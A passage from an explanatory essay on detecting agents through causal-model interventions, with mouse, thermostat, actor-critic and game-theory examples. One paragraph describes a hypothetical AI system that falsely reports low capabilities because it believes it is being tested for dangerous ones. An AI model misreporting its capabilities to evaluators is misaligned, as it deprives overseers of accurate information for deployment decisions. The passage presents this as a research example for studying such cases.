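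Background knowledge greatly reduces this number. If the experimenters assume that the floor and the cheese don't adapt to anything, and that events in a single episode don't change any rules, they only need to find out how the mouse's decision rule responds to the two other mechanisms. This takes $4 \times 4 = 16$ experiments, which also cover the tests for terminal edges. In 12 of them, the mouse's decision makes no difference to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse prefers going right when it has nothing to gain either way, it will go left in just two of the 16 experiments, and only those two distinguish it from a toy that always jumps to the right.

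Each experiment also takes many episodes, and the method quickly becomes infeasible for larger systems because the number of possible mechanisms grows so fast. A yes-or-no variable with $k$ yes-or-no causes can depend on them in $2^{2^k}$ deterministic ways, which is 16 for two causes and more than four billion for five.

Everitt wasn't very worried about this, since he thought the work's main value was conceptual. When a reader objected that the paper talks about empirical data and real systems, he conceded that he had put his point slightly too strongly. But he saw these diagrams as a way to make informal arguments precise and their assumptions explicit, and had never intended them for automatic discovery. He suggested using fewer, coarser variables when there are too many, though he expected that this could change the number of agents found.

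Algorithm 3 suggests a way to use the method with fewer tests. A researcher can draw the game graph that seems right, derive from it which rules should respond to changes in which others, and test only the doubtful predictions.

### When two agents look like one

Kenton and colleagues regard the assumption about connected groups as the most restrictive of the five, and they give two examples in which the method fails without it. One is the *assistance game*, a model of a robot helping a human. Only the human knows what the human wants, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Both receive the same utility.

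In a simple version, the human wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses a red or a blue button. The robot sees which button the human pressed and brings a drink. Both get utility 1 if it is the right drink and 0 if it isn't. If the robot brings tea when the button is red, the human should press red for tea. The experimenters then reverse the utility, so that both get 1 for the wrong drink. The human should now swap buttons if the robot's rule stays fixed, and the robot should swap drinks if the human's rule stays fixed. So there is a terminal edge from the utility's mechanism to each of the two decision rules. These edges link the two decisions, so Algorithm 2 reports one agent that both presses the buttons and brings the drinks.

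Kenton and colleagues' version has two decisions for the human and two for the robot, and the algorithm assigns all four to a single agent. They believe the mechanised graph is correct and only the last step, which groups the decisions into agents, goes wrong. This mistake can matter in practice because a single agent would never misunderstand its own signals. A human and a robot could follow different conventions about the buttons, and then every drink would be wrong.

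They suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might distinguish one agent from two. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules don't form a loop. The button game has such a loop because the best rule for the human depends on the robot's rule and vice versa. A single agent with a good memory would not. But if someone writes themselves a coded note, forgets what it was about, and later has to act on it, the causal graph is the same as in the button game, so this test would count that one person as two agents.

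This problem can arise even when the agents don't cooperate. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents who both care about the number of bicycles, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. If the graph contains the number of bicycles but no separate utility for each agent, both decision rules have a terminal edge from the same mechanism. Algorithm 2 would then combine the two opponents into one agent.

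Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent when a simpler, single-agent model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, a model that treated each country as an agent had an error 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the original outcome. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. By this standard, the human and the robot are one agent only to the extent that they coordinate reliably, which Algorithm 2 doesn't check.

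### When an agent disappears

In Kenton and colleagues' other example, an agent's decision has no effect on its own utility. A bakery can illustrate their graph. Each morning it bakes either good or bad bread, and a customer decides whether to come without knowing which. The customer gains 1 from good bread, loses 1 from bad bread and gets 0 by staying home. The bakery gains 1 if the customer comes, and both kinds of bread cost the same to make.

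On any particular day, the bread can't affect whether the customer comes, but the bakery's rule for baking can, because customers will learn to come if the bread is always good. The assumption about maximizing utility excludes this influence, since each agent chooses its rule while taking the other agents' rules as given. All baking rules are then equally good for the bakery, and it always picks the same one. No arrow points into its decision rule, so Algorithm 2 labels the bread and the bakery's earnings as chance events, leaving the customer as the only agent.

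A real bakery would care about its reputation, but the method would still miss the bakery. Algorithm 1 holds the customer's rule fixed when it tests for arrows into the bakery's rule, and a bakery gains nothing from a good reputation if its customers can't change their habits. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that care about their reputation.

Game theorists study this kind of influence as *commitment*. Mishra and colleagues use a game with the following payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the first player:

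| | Second player goes left | Second player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| First player plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the first player whatever the second does. The second player expects this and goes left, so the first player gets 2. If the first player publicly commits to bottom, the second goes right, and the first gets 3. Committing to choose by a coin toss is even better, with an expected payoff of 3.5. But neither commitment is a best response, because once the second player goes right, the first would do better by playing top. An agent that understands how its policy influences others may therefore violate the assumptions under which the method is guaranteed to discover it.

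The commitment works only if the second player knows about it. If the first player secretly commits to bottom, the second still goes left and the first gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give the figure as 2, but this doesn't match their payoffs.)

### Agents who know about only some of the changes

A secret commitment is an intervention that one player knows about and the other doesn't. Mishra and colleagues prove that any combination of such interventions can be arranged as a series of simple steps. Each step changes how a variable depends on its causes, changes a mechanism, adds a variable or removes one. Each agent chooses its policy at the point in the series when the game is exactly as that agent sees it. To predict the outcome, one applies some of the changes, finds an equilibrium, fixes the policies of the agents who won't learn of any further changes, and continues with the remaining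 changes. The calculation is intractable in general, like most inference in such models.

A later step can also undo an earlier one. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the designer told only Alice that both prisoners would go free if both cooperated. The designer could withdraw this offer after Alice chooses but before Bob does. Her decision would be the same either way, because it depends on what she has heard. An experimenter could therefore announce a change without making it to test whether a person adapts.

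The method can miss an agent that responds to a change if the agent knows only part of what changed. Suppose the mouse learns that the cheese has moved, but not that a conveyor belt now determines where the mouse ends up. It keeps heading for the cheese even though its decision has no effect, so it fails the test just like the mouse that acts out of habit.

But the agents don't have to know everything. Mishra and colleagues imagine a worker who has another job offer and a firm that has new hiring quotas, where neither knows about the other's change. Each can still respond to the change in its own payoffs. The experiments can reveal both agents as long as each also finds out when its own decision stops having any effect, though the experiments may miss some of the arrows between the two decision rules.

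An agent may also be wrong about the game from the start. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's actual parameters, and acknowledge that doing without this assumption would complicate matters. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and allows agents to have mistaken beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs.

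In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1, and the human can observe them. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying the system. But the system believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities and that the human will learn about them only from its report, so it always reports that they are low. When they are high, the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy the system. The system's expected utility is therefore $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, whereas it would have got 1 by reporting honestly.

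To predict behaviour in such cases, Foxabbott and colleagues start with the most deeply nested beliefs, such as what the system thinks the human thinks, and work outwards, finding a best response at each level. If experimenters change what the human actually rewards but the system's beliefs stay the same, the system will keep reporting low capabilities, as a machine with a fixed output would. To change its reports, they would have to change what the system believes the human rewards.

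## Why can passive prediction miss the difference?

The spring-loaded toy was easy to tell from the mouse because we already knew how it worked. Suppose instead that somebody builds a clockwork mouse that looks and moves just like the real one and always sets off to the right. (This is an invented example, which doesn't come from Kenton and colleagues.) The floor and the cheese are as before, with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$. The real mouse has finished learning, so it always goes right too. An observer who only watches will see four outcomes:

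| Where the mouse ends up | Cheese? | Real mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Right | No | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Left | Yes | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Left | No | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Watching more episodes only improves the estimates of the same four numbers. Any score of goal-directedness that depends only on this behaviour must be the same for both mice. But if the experimenters permanently move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the clockwork mouse succeeds with probability 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the real mouse once it has adapted.

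Object-level interventions don't reveal the difference either. If the experimenters carry either mouse to the left-hand square in a single episode, it finds cheese there with probability 0.1. So the two mice are interventionally equivalent if the stated set contains only interventions of this kind.

The real mouse's decision rule depends on $p$ and $q$, while the clockwork mouse's rule is constant. The observer sees the mice only at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, where both rules give the same value, so these observations can't show whether a mouse's rule depends on $p$ and $q$.

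### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

This problem is very general. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) studied when the answers at one of Pearl's three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) determine the answers at the next. A level *collapses* into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If doing collapsed into seeing, we could work out the effect of every intervention from correlations alone.

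According to their *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*, the levels almost never collapse. If a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models, the chance that it has a collapse is zero. The levels of seeing and doing never collapse into each other. Whatever the true model is, some other model gives the same observed probabilities but different results for at least one intervention.

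One of their examples involves a treatment. Half of all patients recover with or without it, a quarter never recover, and a quarter recover only if they get it. The doctors happen to treat half of the patients who would recover anyway, all of those who never recover, and none of those who need the treatment to recover. In the records, 50% of treated patients recover and so do 50% of untreated patients. A treatment that does nothing could produce the same records. But if the doctors treated everybody, 75% would recover with the treatment that helps some patients, and 50% with the one that does nothing.

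The proof that observed probabilities never fully determine the effects of interventions builds a rival model in one of two ways. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival has a single hidden variable that determines all the observed ones, so no observed variable affects any other. If no variable in the true model affects another, the rival adds an effect that doesn't show up in the observed probabilities, as in the treatment example. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a deterministic version of the problem, in which models share the same history but predict different outcomes for an intervention.

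A mechanised causal model is itself a causal model, so the theorem covers the mouse. It doesn't cover the job market, where the two decision rules depend on each other, because Bareinboim and colleagues assume no loops. The theorem guarantees only that some question about interventions will be left open, without identifying which. The clockwork mouse example shows that whether a thing adapts can be one of the open questions.

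Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem still allows causal inference. People often draw causal conclusions from observations by adding assumptions, for example about which variables can affect which. An observer could assume that anything that looks like a mouse can learn, and would then correctly predict what the real mouse does when the cheese moves. But this assumption more or less contains the answer, and the observer can't use the recordings to check it.

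The same difficulty arises when we use the results of experiments to infer what would have happened under different circumstances. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no amount of data can verify an assumption strong enough to allow such inferences in general, even if we know the order in which the variables take their values. So the assumptions that would settle claims such as "she could have refused" may be impossible to verify.

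### Predicting a system that we know is an agent

The observer might have an easier task if they already knew that a system was an agent and what it wanted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI tries to make as many patients healthy as possible, and its beliefs about the effects of both treatments are correct for the patients it has treated so far. The paper calls such an AI *grounded*.

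There are five equally common types of patient. Neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type, but both can see the patient's blood pressure, $Z$, which is either 0 or 1.

| Type | Blood pressure $Z$ | Healthy with A? | Healthy with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets $Z$ to 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them?

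Types 1 and 4 already have $Z = 1$, so the drug makes no difference to them. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to treatment when $Z = 1$, so the AI could have different beliefs about this. In one world model, B works for types 3 and 5 once they take the drug, and nothing works for type 2. B then succeeds with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. In another world model, A works for all three types and B for none of them, so A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. Both models fit everything the AI has done and every result the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices.

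We can calculate how far apart such models can be. With B, the patients who already have $Z = 1$ contribute 0.4 to the success rate. The other patients make up 60%, so B's success rate on the drug is between 0.4 and 1. With A, it is between 0.2 and 0.8. If B does as badly as possible and A as well as possible, B's advantage over A is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. In the opposite case, A's advantage over B is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. These are the bounds that Bellot and colleagues report. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

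Their Theorem 1 gives the general condition for ruling out a decision $d^*$ when an intervention sets $Z$ to some value $z$. If the AI sees nothing about the patient before it decides, the condition is that some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] > P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $Y$ is the AI's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and the subscripts show which decision the AI takes. The left-hand side is the worst that $d$ could do after the intervention, and the right-hand side is the best that $d^*$ could do. If the condition fails for every $d$, there is always a world model that fits the data and makes $d^*$ the better choice.

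The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in the data. Among patients with $Z = 1$, treatment B always works and A works half the time. If 90% of patients had $Z = 1$ instead of 40%, B would succeed at least 90% of the time on the drug and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A. With these success rates, the observer can rule out A once more than two thirds of patients have $Z = 1$.

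Seeing the AI succeed in several different environments also helps, because each one eliminates some candidate world models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision if the AI learns only that blood pressure will work differently from now on and the observer doesn't know how the AI interprets this.

These results assume a lot in the observer's favour. If the AI's probability for any event may be off by up to 0.1, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 loosen to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead cares about its own measure of health, which is positive at least 90% of the time when the observed measure is, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds are −1 and give no information.

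Some of an AI's beliefs are even harder to infer from its behaviour. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been just as good had that person belonged to a different group, such as another gender. Bellot and colleagues prove that, however an AI behaves, it could believe its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense or believe they are far from fair.

The hospital could learn more about the medical AI by telling it about the drug and watching which treatment it recommends. This is like moving the cheese permanently, because the AI can respond to the change. If it recommends A, the observer can rule out the first world model.

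### A theorem that seems to imply the opposite

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) proves a result that sounds much more optimistic than the discussion so far, which suggests that prediction reveals almost nothing about causes. The aim was to find which features of an image cause some behaviour in whoever sees it.

In the main example, the images are black and white and may contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, both or neither. Horizontal bars make the behaviour more likely. Vertical bars have no effect, but a hidden factor produces them and also makes the behaviour more likely. Both kinds of bar therefore help to predict the behaviour, although painting a vertical bar onto an image doesn't make the behaviour any more likely.

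Chalupka and colleagues group the images in two ways. Two images *predict alike* if the behaviour is equally likely after an observer sees either of them. They *cause alike* if the behaviour is equally likely after an experimenter puts either of them in front of the viewer without changing anything else. The example has four predictive groups, one for each combination of bars, but only two causal groups, images with horizontal bars and images without them.

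According to the *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, for almost all probability distributions, images that lead to the same prediction about a behavior also have the same effect on it. A causal group, made up of images with the same effect, may combine several predictive groups, but it almost never splits one. This can save a huge number of experiments. There are $2^{100}$ black-and-white images with ten by ten pixels, but if they fall into four predictive groups, the experimenter needs to test only one image from each.

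To see why exceptions are rare, consider a shop that puts up either a red or a blue poster for ice cream. Half of all days are sunny. These are the chances that a passer-by buys an ice cream:

| | Cloudy day | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| Red poster | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blue poster | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The blue poster sells more ice cream than the red one in any weather, but the shopkeeper uses the red one on three quarters of sunny days and only a quarter of cloudy days. The advantage of the blue poster and the advantage of sunny weather cancel out, so exactly half of passers-by buy ice cream under either poster. Both posters therefore predict the same purchase rate, even though switching from red to blue would raise it. If the shopkeeper used the red poster slightly more often on sunny days, the two rates would differ. The proof shows that an exception always requires a precise coincidence of this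 kind.

The Coarsening Theorem is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Experimenters can use the first to decide which experiments to skip, but the second implies that they can't skip all of them. Someone who has only watched people look at images knows that vertical bars predict the behaviour but not whether they cause it. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the Coarsening Theorem to effects as complicated as their causes, such as the activity of many neurons, and notes that observation alone generally can't determine the causal groups.

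In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) extend the theorem to continuous quantities by dividing them into intervals. They also point out that if every state has a different effect, each group contains just one state. In that case the theorem doesn't save any experiments.

### Does the theorem apply to the mice?

The real mouse and the clockwork mouse lead to the same prediction about getting the cheese. If we treat the mice as two "images" and getting the cheese as the behaviour, the Coarsening Theorem suggests that they also have the same causal effect on that behaviour. They do in the theorem's sense, because if an experimenter replaces one mouse with the other and leaves everything else unchanged, the chance of getting the cheese is still 0.70. But the theorem covers only swapping the mice, and the difference between them appears when somebody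 changes $p$ or $q$.

We could instead treat the settings $q = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ as the two "images", and going left as the behaviour. This is closer to what we want to know, but $q = 0.1$ never occurs in the data. The probability of going left given $q = 0.1$ is therefore undefined, and this setting doesn't belong to any predictive group.

The theorem's guarantee for "almost all" distributions doesn't help when a mechanism never varies. In the proof, the phrase covers distributions that differ in how often each image occurs and in how the behaviour depends on the image and on hidden factors. Distributions in which some setting never occurs, including those with a mechanism that never varies, make up a negligible fraction of these, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

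Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, raise a more general doubt about the theorem. It counts distributions by volume, as if somebody had chosen each probability independently from a continuous range, and they note that the result is significant only for people who accept this way of counting. The assumption fits the clockwork mouse poorly, since its builder deliberately copied the real one. Similarly, the shopkeeper might change posters until both seemed to sell equally well, which would create a coincidence that random choice almost never would.

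### When the world changes by itself

Passive prediction can distinguish the two mice much better if the mechanisms vary on their own. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in summer ($q = 0.9$) and on the left in winter ($q = 0.1$), and each season is long enough for the real mouse to learn. Every winter, an observer can see the clockwork mouse's success rate drop and stay low, while the real mouse's soon recovers.

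If $p$ and $q$ never change, each episode has the same probabilities whatever happened before. The episodes then have only one minimal predictive state, as a series of fair coin tosses does, and it is the same for both mice. A world model that keeps only what it needs for prediction could therefore treat the two mice as the same kind of thing.

When the seasons change, the two mice behave identically in summer but differently in winter, so an observer in summer needs to know which mouse is on the floor to predict what it will do in winter. If the past contains any evidence of which mouse it is, such as a record of last winter or a faint ticking noise, then pasts with different evidence lead to different predictions and belong to different states. The minimal predictive state can then distinguish the two mice even in summer.

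A natural change, like the experimenters' changes to the ice, reveals nothing if going right is still the best choice. It also has to last long enough for the real mouse to notice it.

In theory, a minimal predictive state must distinguish the mice even if winter accounts for only one episode in a thousand. But when the change is this rare, a system that learns from limited data may never learn the distinction, because treating every mouse as clockwork would make it wrong about the direction in at most one episode in a thousand.

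A run of bad luck can affect a mouse in the same way as a change in the mechanism. A mouse that never quite settles might try the other side after failing to find cheese five times in a row. Even with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, a mouse that goes right will have such a run about once every 600 episodes, so someone who watched long enough would see it switch. The clockwork mouse could go left equally often at random, but then it wouldn't do so specifically after failures. If its maker added a mechanism that counted failures and changed direction after five in a row, the clockwork mouse would have a simple way of adapting. The two mice therefore match perfectly only if the real mouse has stopped reacting to individual episodes.

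Natural variation can also mislead. Suppose a second clockwork mouse contains a thermometer and goes left when it is cold and right when it is warm. It gets the cheese as often as the real mouse does, because temperature happens to be a good predictor of where the cheese is. But if the experimenters moved the cheese to the left in the middle of summer, this mouse would keep going right.

Once both seasons occur in the data, the Coarsening Theorem applies to them, and it makes unchanged behaviour more informative than changed behaviour. If a mouse behaves the same in summer and winter, then, except when effects cancel exactly, it would also ignore the cheese if an experimenter moved it. If its behaviour differs, it may be responding to the cheese or to something else that changes with the seasons, and an experimenter would have to move the cheese to find out which.

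### Experiments inside a learned world model

Moving cheese is easy, but experiments on people or large companies may be expensive, dangerous or unethical. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their algorithms could be especially useful in software simulations, where experiments are easier to run. This works well if a programmer wrote the simulation's rules and included how each part learns. It works less well if the simulation is a world model that an AI system learned from observations.

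Suppose we train one world model on recordings of the real mouse and another on recordings of the clockwork mouse, with $p$ and $q$ fixed throughout. Since the recordings follow the same probabilities, they could be identical. If they are, and we train both models in the same way from the same initial settings, the models will end up identical too. If we then set $q$ to 0.1 inside each model, both will make the same prediction about where the mouse goes, so at least one of them is wrong about its mouse.

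More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, while the length of the description needed for questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. According to the paper, this is one reason training a model to predict observations may not teach it to predict the effects of interventions, at least in the worst case.

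In practice, a large world model would probably have been trained on data about many other animals in changing conditions. It might predict that anything resembling a mouse will follow the cheese, which would be correct for the real mouse and wrong for the clockwork one. If its data also included ticking mice that never adapt, it might get both right. Either way, its prediction about this particular mouse would be based on data about other animals.

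So if we run Algorithm 1 inside a learned world model, we find the agents that the model represents, which may not be the agents that exist. A model that has learned only from summer recordings may have no arrow from the cheese to the real mouse's decision rule. Algorithm 2 would then label the mouse's decision a chance event. Another model might give the clockwork mouse an arrow it doesn't have in reality.

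This can still be worth knowing, because an AI that plans with a world model will act on what the model represents. If the model represents the real mouse as clockwork, an AI trying to keep cheese away from the mouse might move the cheese to the left. The plan would work until the mouse learned where the cheese was.

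## Does the answer depend on how the system is described?

To test whether a mouse is an agent by moving its cheese, we first have to decide which part of the world is the mouse. This is easy to decide for a mouse but harder for a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if a heater began to cool the room. Suppose the thermostat's target is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. It doesn't adapt to the change, so by their definition it isn't an agent.

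The thermostat's action responds to temperature, but the definition is about its decision rule, "on below 20 °C", which stays the same whatever the heater does.

Now draw the boundary wider, so that the system includes the people who designed the thermostat. Had they known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches it on above 20 °C. The thermostat together with its creation process is therefore an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. In this method, a training process adjusts an AI system's policy to earn more reward. After training, the policy is usually frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so in general it isn't an agent. The training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. (Language models are a harder case, since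 they can adapt within a conversation even when frozen.)

Widening the system's boundary doesn't always add the expected goal. For example, the clockwork mouse's maker copied a real mouse that had learned to go right. If the cheese had been on the left, the real mouse would have learned to go left, and so would the copy. But the maker would have copied the real mouse's direction even if a conveyor belt had made the clockwork mouse's direction irrelevant. The clockwork mouse's response to the cheese's location therefore doesn't depend on what its direction achieves, so the arrow from the cheese isn't terminal. The maker is an agent, but one who wanted a good likeness and didn't build the clockwork mouse to get cheese.

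### Agents that inherit their agency

In the forum discussion of the work by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt suggested calling systems that adapt by themselves "proper agents", as distinct from systems that inherit their agency from whatever made them. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so Everitt regards it as reflecting a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He thought an ant defending its queen probably wouldn't quite be a proper agent either, but a human would be, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

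The distinction comes down to when the change happens:

| System | Adapts if the change comes after it exists? | Would have been different if the change had come earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Frozen policy | Generally no | Yes, through training |
| Spinal reflex | No | Yes, through evolution |
| Human | Yes | Yes |

So people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may agree on the result of every experiment but have different experiments in mind. MacDermott and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. They borrow a scale from Dennett, who separates agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They propose intervening at different timescales, which would let an experimenter place a system on this scale without first deciding whether the process that created the system is part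 of it.

Others look only inside the system. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that agency requires a system to change its own rules for processing information in response to its past activity. Memory isn't enough if the rules stay fixed. Their condition excludes an ordinary thermostat, even one that adjusts its threshold, and would presumably exclude a frozen policy too. A mouse that learns about ice would meet the condition, but they don't claim that meeting it is enough for agency.

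### Three models of one thermometer

The choice of variables also affects the answer. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint $B$, from which a factory builds a thermometer $T$. The variable $C$ is whether the thermometer's reading is correct. The causal graph is $B \to T \to C$. To make the example concrete, suppose thermometers come only in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the customers use Celsius.

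One modeller includes all three variables. If the customers switch to Fahrenheit, the designer draws a Fahrenheit blueprint. If the customers still use Celsius but the factory starts making the opposite kind of thermometer from each blueprint, the designer also draws a Fahrenheit blueprint, because that now produces a Celsius thermometer. This modeller concludes that the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its goal.

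Another modeller leaves out the blueprint and finds that the factory produces Fahrenheit thermometers when customers use Fahrenheit. In this model, the thermometer is the decision. If the factory misreads blueprints and the designer compensates, this modeller sees no change, because the factory still produces the same thermometers.

The last modeller leaves out whether the thermometer's reading is correct. In this model, the blueprint changes when the factory misreads blueprints, and the thermometer affects nothing else. The designer therefore seems to want the thermometer for its own sake.

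| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The symbol $\tilde T$ has two meanings, so the models don't contradict each other about whether the thermometer's mechanism adapts. When the model includes the blueprint, $\tilde T$ is how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't depend on what customers want. When the model leaves the blueprint out, $\tilde T$ is how often the factory makes each kind of thermometer, which does depend on what customers want.

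In general, if a model leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, the method labels those causes as utilities. Similarly, if the model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the method labels those effects as decisions. For example, if we drop the cheese from the model of the mouse, and the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse still switches direction when the ice gets slippery enough. The method therefore identifies being in the right-hand square as the mouse's goal, although in the full model it was only a means of getting the cheese. The reduced model predicts the mouse's behaviour correctly only as long as the cheese is still usually on the right.

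All three models of the thermometer contain an agent. Zachary Kenton wrote on the forum that he expected the presence of agency to survive when a modeller uses fewer, coarser variables, though the number of agents and the labels might change. He had no results on this, and the paper says more cautiously that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered. Agency can't survive every simplification, because a model with a single variable has no arrows between mechanisms, so the method can never find an agent in it. MacDermott and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which Mr Jones waters his grass with a sprinkler that then breaks. In a model that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, he no longer has any agency, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

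### Two agents or one?

In an example from reinforcement learning, the number of agents depends on how the system is described. In an *actor-critic* system, one component, the actor, chooses an action, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step. The action $A$ affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic's output $Q$ is a list with one estimate for each action. The actor's utility is the estimate for the action it chooses, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when that estimate matches the reward.

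Suppose there are two actions and two states, both numbered 0 and 1. A reward arrives with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and action 0 does so with probability 0.2. The critic's best estimates are then

$$Q(0) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26,$$
$$Q(1) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

so the actor chooses action 1. If the two actions swap their effects, the critic learns to swap its estimates. The actor then switches to action 0 and the average reward is still 0.74.

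The system as a whole adapts, but Algorithm 1 tests for an arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule by fixing every other mechanism, including the critic's rule. With the old estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing action 1 and the average reward falls to 0.26, so there is no arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$. The critic's rule does respond to $\tilde S$, and the actor's rule responds to the critic's. Algorithm 2 therefore reports two agents, whose utilities are the size of the estimates and their accuracy rather than the reward.

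If we leave the critic and both these utilities out of the model, we can no longer hold the estimates fixed. The actor's rule now responds to the mechanisms of the state and the reward, and the method identifies a single agent whose utility is the reward. Whether an influence counts as direct, and so gets an arrow, depends on which other variables are in the model.

Kenton and colleagues say that both graphs describe the system accurately, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the simpler one does. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the probabilities of reward in the two states. In both models, the actor chooses action 1 exactly when

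$$s_1 r_1 + (1-s_1) r_0 \ge s_0 r_1 + (1-s_0) r_0.$$

The models therefore agree under any change to the effects of the actions or the rewards, but not when someone tampers with the critic. If someone swaps the critic's two estimates and leaves the world the same, the actor chooses action 0 and earns 0.26. The simpler model has no variable that can represent this swap, so its use to conclude that the system wants reward is valid only for a stated set of interventions that leaves the critic alone.

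Two descriptions of a system can both be right, but some descriptions are wrong. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of this kind of analysis by pointing to a third, reasonable-looking graph that treated the critic as the only agent. Standard analysis of this graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that the system is trying to influence them, in an intuitive and practical sense, and that the graph is wrong because it doesn't label the actor's choice as a decision. An experiment can confirm this, since changing the critic's rule changes what the actor does.

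Jørgensen and colleagues also show that two agents with the same goal can't always be modeled as one. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two players who each respond as well as possible to the other's choice can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A one-agent model would wrongly rule out this outcome. If each player instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model is valid.

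Another result limits when redescribing a system can create an agent. If the mechanisms underlying a coarse variable never respond to other mechanisms, the coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent, provided that the coarse model is a faithful abstraction and keeps all distinctions between the variable's direct causes. Describing the spring-loaded toy more coarsely therefore can't by itself make it an agent.

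A model that leaves out a relevant distinction can make a fixed mechanism appear to change. For example, an automatic door might open for people but not for dogs, while a coarse model records only that something approached. If 90% of those approaching are people on weekdays and 30% at weekends, the door's response to an approach appears to change at weekends, even though the door still follows the same rule.

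### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

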